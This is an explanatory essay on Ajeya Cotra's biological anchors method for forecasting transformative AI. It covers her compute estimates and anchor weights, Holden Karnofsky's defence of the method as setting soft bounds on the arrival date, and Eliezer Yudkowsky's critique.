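# Biological anchors as soft bounds on when transformative AI arrives

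## What the biological anchors report estimates

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. It uses the computation that went into producing human intelligence as a guide to how much computation people would need to build a machine of comparable ability, then estimates the year in which someone could pay for that much. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, developed the method in a long draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She called the draft a work in progress and said it did not represent the foundation's institutional view.

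The draft still had wide influence. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey on AI timing in which the draft ranked second among the sources people deferred to, behind "inside view", a person's own reasoning.

Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky also matter to the argument over the report. Karnofsky helped to lead Open Philanthropy and wrote a blog, Cold Takes. The foundation funded a great deal of AI safety work in 2021, so its view of when transformative AI would arrive had consequences. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, put its funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the web forum that carried much of the debate, and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied how to make very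 capable AI systems act as their makers intend. He rejected Cotra's method and expected transformative AI sooner than she did.

### Training, FLOP and transformative AI

Training a modern AI model amounts to trial and error on a huge scale. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), gives the example of voice recognition. The model receives an audio file, guesses the words, and then receives the right answer. After millions of rounds, it transcribes speech reliably. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about 10^11 parameters.

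A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. Cotra used it as her marker for the largest run of 2019. Because the quantities vary so much, people in this debate count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

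Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Alexander notes that training GPT-3 on the modest computers that can run it would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI whose effect on the world is at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra interprets this economically as growth speeding up about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. Her calculation is about a narrower "transformative model", a single model from one training run whose many copies would together have that effect. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary of the method for lay readers, focuses more concretely on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

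### The order of the calculation

Cotra's model has four steps:

1. Estimate how much FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that figure year by year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how much FLOP a dollar will buy, and how many dollars the largest project will spend.
4. Read off, for each year, the probability that the run is affordable.

The first step draws on an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy analyst, that the human brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. He reasoned partly that the brain has about 10^15 synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to about one FLOP. Cotra took 10^15 as her central figure and multiplied it by ten because human designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain. Her model therefore uses about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second",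 the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second.

That is only the cost of running the model. For four of the six anchors she converts it into a cost of training with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The bracket gives the number of pieces of experience the model needs, with K and α taken from theory and past training runs. H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the length of each piece, roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Alexander observes that a slot machine produces a result in a second, whereas a new company may take ten years.

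Cotra estimates the cost of training a model, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person can. She assumes 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, training takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a generous assumption for 2020, this would cost $200 million, and she was not surprised that nobody had spent it.

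### The six anchors

For the transformative model itself Cotra did not settle on one answer. She spread her probability over six hypotheses, each a wide distribution of its own, and kept 10% back for the chance that all six are too low. From cheapest to dearest, they are:

| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
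| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale network; horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model at brain speed with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes; horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-scale network; horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-scale network; horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
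| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the 10^9 seconds of a 32-year upbringing, which gives 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra raised the median a thousandfold, partly because AI models learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She then discounted the low end of every distribution, because if 10^23 FLOP or even a few orders of magnitude more were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. This correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

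The neural-network anchors all assume a model of about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and differ only in horizon. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Short horizons would be enough if learning to predict what comes next takes up most of the training computation, which several researchers she consulted found plausible. The argument for long horizons is that a transformative model probably has to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and natural selection shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years. Cotra gave the middle range the most weight. She thought that human feedback and breaking long tasks into short steps could plausibly shorten a horizon of years by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

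The genome anchor is based on the idea that human researchers might match evolution, which searched among compact genomes that code for large brains. The human genome holds only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, so the model would need relatively few parameters and little data. Cotra was sceptical because nobody in 2020 built networks that did so much computation with so few parameters. She also argued that if the approach worked, a model that could learn new video games would have cost a few million dollars and should already have existed.

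The evolution anchor gives the largest estimate, about 10^41 FLOP. It multiplies about 10^16 seconds of animal history by about 10^25 FLOP per second for all the nervous systems alive at any one time. Cotra thought human designers could do better than natural selection; the anchor would be the right guide if they could not.

Some summaries of the report give different numbers. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, swaps the weights of the short- and long-horizon anchors. Alexander rounds the three neural-network medians to 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP. His long-horizon figure differs most from the report's, by a factor of 100.

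The weights matter most when added up, starting with the anchor that requires the least compute. Cotra put 35% on the three lowest anchors, 80% on the long-horizon network or a lower anchor being enough, and 90% on the evolution anchor or a lower one being enough. She gave a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor falls short. She thought a critic could defend 25%, but she did not see how anyone would defend 50%.

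### From FLOP to dates

In the remaining steps, Cotra projected trends. For algorithms, she relied on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, since nobody could yet optimise directly for a transformative task. She assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

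As a rough example, a training run requiring 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars ($10^16) in 2020. Halving every 2.5 years, the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of 256 over twenty years. If algorithms improve at the same pace, the number of FLOP needed also falls by a factor of 256, and the run would cost about $150 billion in 2040. Spending on Cotra's path reaches about $180 billion by then, so the run becomes affordable around 2040. Because the two gains multiply, forecasters speak of effective compute, the computation used times the gain from better algorithms.

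Cotra started with a probability distribution over the amount of computation needed to train a transformative model. For each year, she estimated how much computation the largest project could buy, and used the share of the distribution below that amount as her probability that transformative AI arrives by that year. She assumed that it would not arrive this century if the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, which caps the total probability at 90%.

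Cotra's biological anchors report estimates a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander judges that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, mainly because effective compute grew much faster than she had projected.

### Medians and bounds

Much of the later argument depends on what kind of estimates these numbers are. Suppose that in an exam with 100 students, half have handed in their papers after 130 minutes and 90 have after 165. At 180 minutes, the invigilators collect the rest.

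The median is 130 minutes, so a student picked at random is as likely to finish before then as after. The hard upper bound is 180 minutes, because the rules don't let anyone go past it. The soft upper bound is 165 minutes. A student has a 90% chance of finishing by then, and anyone who quotes the figure should include that probability.

A soft upper bound also gives very little information about how far below it the typical value lies. Someone who knows only that 90% of students finish within 165 minutes cannot tell whether the typical student needs 40 minutes or 150. A point forecast, meaning a single most likely date or a median treated as one, requires an estimate of that typical value.

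Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2052. She puts the probability of arrival by 2100 at almost 80%, which makes that year a soft upper bound. She gives no hard upper bound, because she allowed for the possibility that transformative AI requires more computation than any of the anchors. The evolution anchor is a soft upper bound on the computation required, since she put about 90% probability on that amount or less being enough. Epoch AI describes the whole exercise as a soft upper bound, because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI and another route could open sooner.

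Cotra assumes in her 90% estimate that researchers have the data and training environments they need. Turning this bound on computation into a bound on a date also requires trusting the projections of prices and spending, and believing that people would find a way to use the computation.

### The order of the exchange

Cotra worked on the report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She posted it to LessWrong on September 18, 2020, as *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that it might well contain errors.

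In November 2021, Karnofsky published the post on bounding on his blog, Cold Takes. He granted many of the complaints he had heard about the biological anchors method, but argued that it was useful for setting bounds on the plausible dates, though not for picking the most likely one. He offered this as a clarification and thought that Cotra mostly agreed.

Yudkowsky's essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, came out in December 2021. The bounding interpretation was therefore published before his criticism and did not begin as a concession to it. Karnofsky responded later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, where he wrote that no input influenced his own thinking about timelines more than Cotra's method, apart from trust in other people's judgement.

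## Karnofsky's case that the anchors bound the date

Karnofsky opens his defence of the biological anchors method by agreeing with most of its critics. He values the method for estimating the year by which it would be surprising if transformative AI had not arrived.

### What he concedes

Karnofsky thinks developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI the way Cotra's model assumes, by trial and error in one enormous training run. He expects a more gradual path, in which narrow systems such as voice recognition and translation prove useful first and attract money and attention. Businesses then build these systems into more of their work, collect data on how people use them, and learn what limits the systems. The systems become less narrow, partly through bigger training runs and partly through better designs. At some point a combination of them does enough scientific and technological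 work to be transformative, without anyone paying for a single "master run".

He also thinks computation is probably not the only serious obstacle. A developer has to hire researchers, run experiments and, above all, find a way for the model to attempt the key task a huge number of times. This is simple for voice recognition, where each attempt needs only a recording and its transcript. In 2021 nobody had an equally simple way for a model to attempt a year of scientific research a million times, and Karnofsky accepts that setting one up may be prohibitively difficult.

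These omissions could move the date a long way in either direction. Transformative AI could take far longer than Cotra estimates if developers cannot get the right data, or if models cannot learn certain tasks through any amount of trial and error. It could come far sooner if someone, perhaps borrowing from neuroscience, designs an algorithm that needs much less experience to learn.

Karnofsky contrasts the method with climate models. As he understands them, climate modellers make a best guess for each major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, then combine the guesses into a prediction. The prediction is uncertain, but it includes all the main factors, so it is an estimate of the temperature itself. Population forecasts work in much the same way. Cotra's calculation leaves out factors that anyone could name in 2021 and that were almost certain to be significant, so her median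 of 2052 is not the same kind of estimate. In his earlier summary on Cold Takes, Karnofsky also wrote that many experts had worked on climate models for decades, while the biological anchors method had hardly any history.

Karnofsky also grants that the inputs are shaky. Cotra had to guess how big a model must be to match the brain, how quickly algorithms and hardware would improve, and how quickly spending would grow. He calls her projections of those trends very simple and sees a lot of room for improvement. He doesn't expect better projections to change the overall picture radically, but he doesn't defend that claim in the post. The claim matters because a bound on the date can be no more reliable than the projections of price and spending behind it.

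### Why a bound can survive the concessions

Suppose a dinner guest's train is in and the walk from the station takes an hour. She might take a taxi or get a lift, so an hour is a much better guess at the latest she will arrive than at when she will actually arrive, as long as the path is open and she sets off promptly.

If developers find a cheaper way than brute-force training to build transformative AI, they will use it and get there sooner, so Karnofsky can admit that the brute-force method is unrealistic and still use it to bound the date. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra's earlier version of this argument, that by the time a developer can afford the route she describes, it is plausible that somebody will succeed by that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky thought most of Yudkowsky's essay attacked her for assuming that modern deep learning would be the method, which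 she had not done.

The concession about data and researchers is more damaging, because a shortage of either could delay the route that uses the most computation as well as those that use less. Karnofsky answers that once computation is plentiful, removing whatever still blocks progress will be worth a great deal of money, and developers will have decades to do it. This is a reason to expect success but not a guarantee, so the bound has to be soft.

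Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether scaling up existing methods could produce transformative AI at all. Yudkowsky called the assumption that it would "not only tentative but probably false", and he expected a scaled-up copy of GPT-3's design to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky replied that a slightly modified version of the assumption was "tentative and probably true". He did not think the exact GPT design would produce transformative AI, but he thought something not too far from it was a strong contender, especially with decades more of new ideas and better training environments. This claim is weaker than the one Yudkowsky rejected and so easier to defend, though Karnofsky acknowledged that people could reasonably dispute it.

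### Three dates and their ranges

Karnofsky makes three statements, each with his own probability and a range within which he could sympathise with someone who disagreed:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

The range covers the probabilities he thinks a well-informed person could hold, not the margin of error on his own figure. If someone gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2060, he would want to know why they were so doubtful.

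Karnofsky bases the 2060 figure mostly on computation. On Cotra's projections, developers will by then be able to afford runs he calls absurdly big, for models ten times the size of a human brain and tasks that take a massive number of computations to attempt even once. He describes this as "swimming in compute". He also considers how much could change in forty years, about the time that had passed by 2021 since Apple released the IIe, an early-1980s personal computer. Researchers could make several big improvements to algorithms, and businesses built around AI could collect data and work on whatever limits the systems. He goes no higher than 75% because transformative AI did not feel close in 2021, and a higher figure would be a lot of confidence about something four decades away.

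Cotra's estimates are less reassuring than the phrase about swimming suggests. She puts the probability that a sufficient run is affordable by 2100 at almost 80%, so more than a fifth of her distribution must still lie beyond what any project could pay for in 2060. On her projections, computation should be abundant by 2060 but might not be enough.

For 2100, Karnofsky points to the evolution anchor. On the same projections, a project could by then afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed. The eighty years to 2100 are also longer than programmable digital computers had existed by 2021. He describes 2100 as "About as far out as I could tell a reasonable-seeming story for". He could accept a 50% probability of transformative AI by then and, with less enthusiasm, one in three. He thinks a forecaster who goes above 90% is ignoring how hard it is to forecast anything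 of this kind.

The 2036 figure rests on different evidence. Cotra described concrete scenarios in which enough computation becomes affordable by then, and some AI researchers Karnofsky knew thought the giant training runs in her model were unnecessary anyway. He added that her projections leave out a possible feedback loop, in which profitable AI products attract investment that speeds up improvements in algorithms and hardware, leading to more profitable products. He also noted on Cold Takes that AI models were about to reach the size of the human brain for the first time. For these reasons he had little sympathy with anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 below 10%.

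### How mild surprise becomes 50%

Karnofsky says he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he translates mild surprise into a probability of about 60% to 65%. Here he lowers it to 50%, because he thinks predicting something so extraordinary carries a "significant" but not overwhelming burden of proof.

Karnofsky chose the size of the discount by judgement. It cuts odds of between 1.5:1 and 1.9:1 to even, a reduction of between a third and nearly a half. He seems to apply a similar discount to his forecast for 2100. He would be "significantly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by that year, yet he gives its arrival by then a probability of only two in three, barely more than he normally means by mild surprise. He doesn't say what the figure would be without the discount.

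In an August 2021 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky explained where the burden of proof comes from. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, people doubt her before they know anything about the company, because very few start-ups become that successful. Their doubt reflects a prior, a starting probability that specific evidence has to shift. He looked for the equivalent prior for transformative AI.

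One candidate came from another Open Philanthropy report, on what it called semi-informative priors. It asks what someone should expect who knows only how long people have been trying to build such AI, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not yet succeeded. Thousands of years of failure would make success in the next few decades unlikely. But the field began in 1956, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort anyone has ever made. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, put that report's best guesses beside other forecasts and his own:

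| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about two in three |

The surveyed researchers were asked about "human-level machine intelligence", which is similar to transformative AI. A minority answered a differently phrased question and gave much later dates.

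Karnofsky remarks that the priors are lower than his own probabilities "but not much lower", and infers that the burden of proof is not enormous. This is fair for 2036 but generous for the later dates. Moving from 13% to 50% multiplies the odds by almost seven, and moving from 20% to two in three multiplies them by eight. Evidence specific to AI has to justify those increases, and for Karnofsky that evidence comes mainly from the biological anchors method.

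Another of his starting points is less favorable to his case. It concerns whether this could be the most important century in history, a claim that goes beyond the arrival of transformative AI. After allowing for how unusual modern times are, he arrives at a prior of about one in a thousand for any given century. His own probability is 15% to 30%, so he accepts that, counted this way, the evidence must raise the prior roughly a hundredfold.

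Karnofsky applied the discount out of caution, even though he thought the method was more likely to put transformative AI too late than too early. His main reason was that human ingenuity could find something far more efficient than brute force. A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* pointed out that when deciding what to do, the burden of proof can fall on those who expect a later date. People who expect transformative AI to be more than a generation away find it easy to put off preparing, and they will lose much more if it comes early and finds them unprepared than they would by preparing too soon.

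### The argument as an inequality

Karnofsky gives the argument in words. Written as an inequality, it is easier to see what he needs to be true. Take some amount of computation, such as the median of Cotra's long-horizon anchor, and a year Y. Then:

P(TAI by Y) ≥ P(S) × P(A given S) × P(R given S and A)

- S is sufficiency: some method that people could find would produce transformative AI with that much computation.
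- A is affordability: by year Y some project can pay for it.
- R is readiness: by year Y the other inputs are in place, including data, researchers and the method itself, and someone goes ahead.

The right-hand side is the probability that all three hold, in which case transformative AI has arrived by year Y. It could also arrive by then even if they don't all hold, for instance through a route that needs a tenth of the computation. The true probability is therefore at least as high as the product.

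Suppose each of the three factors is 0.8, a number chosen for illustration and not taken from Karnofsky. Their product is about 0.51, so someone can be fairly confident at every step and still end up with a probability only slightly above one half. Lowering one factor to 0.5 brings the product down to 0.32, so a reader with serious doubts about any single step gets a much weaker floor.

In the first example, the remaining 0.49 includes worlds where developers build transformative AI some other way, so the probability that it fails to arrive is lower. If developers did so in a quarter of the remaining worlds, the total probability of arrival would be about 0.63.

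Each factor after the first depends on the ones before it, and Karnofsky's argument from incentives concerns this dependence. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that the data and methods will be ready by 2060. But in most worlds where a project can afford that much computation by then, companies have probably spent heavily on AI for decades and have strong reason to remove the remaining obstacles. The chance of readiness in those worlds should therefore be higher than 60%. If readiness has little to do with money, because some tasks resist trial and error, the increase will be small.

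The amount of computation is also a choice, and a larger amount is more likely to be sufficient but less likely to be affordable. Cotra gave a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's requirement or a smaller one is enough. But her evolution analysis alone, as Karnofsky reports it on Cold Takes, gives only about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Multiplying the two gives roughly 45% before any allowance for readiness, well short of his estimate of two in three.

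Most of the support for his 2100 figure must therefore come from the anchors that require less compute. Cotra's total of almost 80% by 2100 is the probability, across all the anchors, that the compute is both sufficient and affordable. For his estimate to be two in three, the probability of readiness would need to be about 0.85 if no other route existed, or somewhat less if other routes add to the total.

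Matthew Barnett argued on Twitter in March 2022 that Cotra's high probability of transformative AI this century depended on fast progress in hardware and algorithms continuing for decades. Karnofsky responded in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* with a more cautious version of the calculation from Cotra's report. It assumes that hardware efficiency doubles every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5 and stops improving after a factor of ten thousand instead of a million. It also uses more pessimistic values for several other inputs. The weighted average still gives a 50% probability by 2100, and only the evolution anchor gives a lower one. Karnofsky called that anchor "a particularly conservative soft upper bound" and said that a median after 2100 would require many overly conservative assumptions at once.

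The cautious version supports Karnofsky's range more than his central figure. If readiness is 0.8, a 50% chance that a sufficient run is affordable gives a floor of 40%. That is above the one in three he treats as the lowest probability a reasonable person could hold, but below his own estimate of two in three.

### Why 2036 needs a separate argument

The inequality gives a minimum probability but no maximum. If the product for 2036 is 0.1, the true probability could be 0.1 or 0.9, because the calculation counts only the brute-force route. A low product means that this route will probably not be open by then, but it gives no information about the others. To defend his ceiling of 50% for 2036, Karnofsky has to argue that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive by any route within fifteen years.

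Karnofsky gives three reasons to doubt that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. If transformative tasks need horizons of months or years, it is hard to imagine having enough computation by then. Even with plenty of computation, fifteen years may be too short to assemble the right data and training environments. A completely different approach could make huge training runs unnecessary, but he sees no particular reason to expect one in that time. Every case he has heard for 2036 "seems to require a number of uncertain pieces to click into place".

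This description fits any single route better than it fits all of them together. A single route succeeds only if all its pieces work, so their probabilities multiply. But only one route has to succeed, so each extra route raises the overall chance of success. Five independent routes with a 15% chance each would give a 56% chance that at least one succeeds. Karnofsky's ceiling holds only if the routes are individually unlikely, as he claims, or if they tend to fail together. They may well fail together, since a shortage of training data would hurt several of them.

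Karnofsky also argues that early dates carry a heavier burden of proof. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and the automation of science he has in mind could mean growth of 100% a year or more. In 2021 he saw no sign of growth speeding up, at least in the most developed economies, which made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. This troubled him less for later dates, because growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run of history, and one Open Philanthropy projection of that pattern reached explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

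The ceilings are therefore more vulnerable to new evidence than the floors. An early arrival of transformative AI would be consistent with a floor of 25% by 2060 but would count against a ceiling of 50% by 2036. By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the discussion of likely dates had moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### Whom the argument addresses

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky wants to shift the intuition about transformative AI that "This is nowhere close to happening, ignore it", which he takes to be most people's view. He distinguishes this view from expert surveys and the conventional wisdom among futurists, which most people also dismiss. People who start from this intuition should find it informative that, within their lifetimes, developers may be able to afford a human-scale training run.

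Karnofsky says the method does much less for someone like Yudkowsky. If people expect transformative AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, Cotra's report gives them no affirmative argument for changing their minds. Karnofsky's own case against short timelines rests mostly on the lack of strong positive arguments for them and on the burden of proof. He makes an exception for short timelines based on biological comparisons, such as the idea that matching one brain's computation would be enough. Cotra examines several of these in detail, and he thought her report was useful for rebutting them.

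Readers can also reach different conclusions from the report. Karnofsky's median was about forty years away, while several people he knew had medians of fifteen years or less, based on their own interpretations of Cotra's analysis. This spread fits a method that sets bounds, since two people who accept the same floors can still disagree by decades about the most likely date. It also answers Yudkowsky's suspicion that the calculation would lead everyone to the customary thirty years.

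*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written for a challenge organised by Training for Good, found his probabilities reasonable given the technical reports he cites. It also judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the Open Philanthropy reports behind those probabilities. The first finding supports his reading of the reports, but it depends on the reports being sound.

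## Yudkowsky's case that the calculation bounds nothing useful

Yudkowsky thinks that no amount of care could have made the biological anchors report sound, because the quantity Cotra was trying to estimate cannot be worked out from biology. He makes his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through an invented conversation, with scenes set between 1988 and 2020. A character named Eliezer speaks for him. The others include Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in the 1980s forecast human-level machines, and Somebody on the Internet, who in 2006 adds up the computation that evolution used. In the longest scene, Eliezer argues with a character named OpenPhil, after Open Philanthropy.

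Yudkowsky wrote OpenPhil's lines himself, so the character's mistakes and concessions don't show what Cotra or Karnofsky would have conceded. At one point he leaves OpenPhil's answer blank and notes that he cannot predict it. OpenPhil is still a serious opponent in places, and forces Eliezer to revise his position on soft upper bounds. Yudkowsky gives the silliest arguments to another character, Chris Humbali, and adds that Open Philanthropy doesn't argue like him.

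The characters discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the general ability of a human mind. The difference between AGI and transformative AI does not matter for this argument.

### Three quantities behind the date

Yudkowsky says the date of AGI depends on three quantities:

- H(t), the computing power available in year t.
- K(t), what people know by then about algorithms and about how minds work.
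- C(K), the computing power that people with knowledge K would need to build AGI.

The letters are not his, but they let his argument fit on one line. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

H(t) ≥ C(K(t))

H, the hardware people have, rises along a fairly steady graph. K, their knowledge, also rises, though nobody has a good way to measure it. C, the hardware they need, falls as knowledge grows, and Yudkowsky says "we know almost nothing" about it. He is confident that H will exceed C some day, but he doesn't think anyone can say when, because that takes all three quantities and only H has a usable graph.

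Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If someone claims that it now takes an IQ of 200 and that the smartest person alive has 190, the law puts the danger 15 years away. That answer is precise but worthless, because nobody had any basis for the 200. Averaging five different estimates of that number would not help. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's anchors have no better basis than the 200, and that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations gives them more authority than they deserve.

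Yudkowsky argues that the human brain supplies only one data point for C, and that it comes from evolution, which had no understanding and used methods unlike anything a laboratory would use. The brain also computes differently from a chip. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, and the brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once, whereas a chip can do a billion steps one after another in a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks that take the brain a great deal of computation should take a chip much less.

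For this and other reasons, Yudkowsky is sure that someone who really understood minds could build one as capable as a person's with less computation than the brain uses. This claim concerns C when knowledge is nearly complete, so it leaves open what C will be in 2040.

When researchers know too little, extra hardware may hardly help. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, averaged the predictions of 107 models. Yudkowsky explains that the team didn't train one much bigger model instead because wider networks gained little and deeper ones didn't work, so nobody at the time had a standard way to turn a lot more computation into better results.

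Commenters under the essay disputed how much ignorance of C matters. Carl Shulman pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the labour going into it had grown by only a few. He credited hardware with more of the progress and concluded that forecasters should give it the most attention. Vanessa Kosoy objected that a workforce of constant size still adds knowledge every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean that knowledge stopped growing.

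Chess offers a partial test. Another commenter used measurements by a researcher named Hippke to study Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern algorithms could have won that title on about a fiftieth of Fritz's computing budget, and the old algorithms on modern hardware could have won it on less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore counted for more in matching the 1995 champion, but algorithms count for far more in matching the programs of 2015, because nobody can practically scale the old algorithms up to that level.

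Not knowing C rules out a forecast but not necessarily a soft upper bound, which needs only a figure that C probably won't exceed, given what people will know by then. That figure still needs a basis, and the chess programs show how it can fail. With the algorithms of 1995, no affordable amount of compute would have matched the play of 2015.

### The record of earlier attempts

Yudkowsky's title describes biological forecasting as a trick that never works, and his main example is Moravec. In the essay, Moravec estimates from how the retina works that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He projects that supercomputers will reach that speed by about 2010 and expects strong AI to follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008 without producing strong AI.

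This counts against a bound as well as a forecast, because 10^13 operations per second would have been wrong as a soft upper bound on the computing power AI would need.

Several commenters doubted that Moravec had forecast 2010. One quoted his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, as predicting a humanlike $10 million computer before 2010 and a humanlike $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Another cited a page giving human equivalence in 40 years, which means 2028. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, thought that even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive for 1988, at least compared with most people's assumption that nothing like that was close. If the later dates are right, Moravec's forecast supports Yudkowsky's case even less.

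Moravec's figure was also far smaller than Cotra's. A machine running at his speed for a year performs about 3 × 10^20 operations. The median of Cotra's lowest anchor is 10^28 FLOP, about thirty million times as much, and the evolution anchor is another thirteen orders of magnitude higher. The failure of Moravec's bound is therefore little evidence against Cotra's much higher ones, unless people have no method that can use the extra computation.

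Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, the quip that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that "a few decades" had been a good answer for decades.

Yudkowsky does not think that people who doubt their own views should fall back on estimates like Cotra's. Humbali says they should, because a forecast spread over more years is less confident and therefore more modest. Eliezer asks him about a forecast spread over far more years than Cotra's, with a median 50,000 years away. By Humbali's rule it is more modest than hers, but it implies about a 99% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali admits is wildly overconfident. Spreading a forecast over more years makes it more confident that AGI will not arrive soon, so self-doubt alone is no reason to move towards 2050.

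### Two exchanges about soft upper bounds

Late in the 2020 scene, OpenPhil asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound on the computation needed for human-level intelligence. OpenPhil adds that if it does, it is surely informative.

Yudkowsky replies that the calculation assumes its imagined method can produce human intelligence at all. He doubts it can, and expects a scaled-up GPT to level off. He compares the assumption to Moravec's, because in both cases nobody knows that a given amount of computation will produce a given result. He adds that the first successful AGI may not even have the properties that Cotra's formula uses as inputs, for instance if a large part of it is not a neural network.

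Yudkowsky's attack on the inputs doesn't refute the calculation as an upper bound. Even if transformative AI arrives sooner by a different route, the route in the calculation could still have produced it by the estimated date.

Yudkowsky's denial that the method works is a much more serious objection, because a method that doesn't work sets no limit on when transformative AI arrives. It challenges the claim that the computation would be sufficient, but he supports it only with his expectation about GPT and the comparison with Moravec. He is also denying something narrower. He doubts that one architecture would work with the training techniques of 2021, whereas the sufficiency claim covers any method people could find by the time they can afford the computation.

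OpenPhil then points to a contradiction. Eliezer has said that Cotra's estimate is predictably too late, but now he says it isn't a soft upper bound. OpenPhil sees two possibilities. If something like the imagined route would work with about as much computation as Cotra allows, then 2050 is a soft upper bound and, since people will probably find a faster route, also an overestimate. If ignorance will make AI require orders of magnitude more computation than biology suggests, then 2050 is neither a soft upper bound nor an overestimate.

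Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice to that" and separates two claims. The first is that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, would reveal very little about when AGI arrives. The second, which he bases on his own view of AI, is that Cotra's dates are too late.

This concedes more than it seems to, because if an estimate is predictably too high, the true value probably lies below it, which makes the estimate a soft upper bound. After the revision, Yudkowsky still believes that transformative AI will probably arrive before 2050. He avoids naming years, but he acknowledges that his behaviour seems to imply a median well before then. He and Karnofsky therefore agree that 2050 is probably late enough, but disagree about why. Karnofsky counts the calculation as a reason. Yudkowsky relies on a general understanding of AI that he deliberately does not quantify, so readers who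 do not already share it cannot check it.

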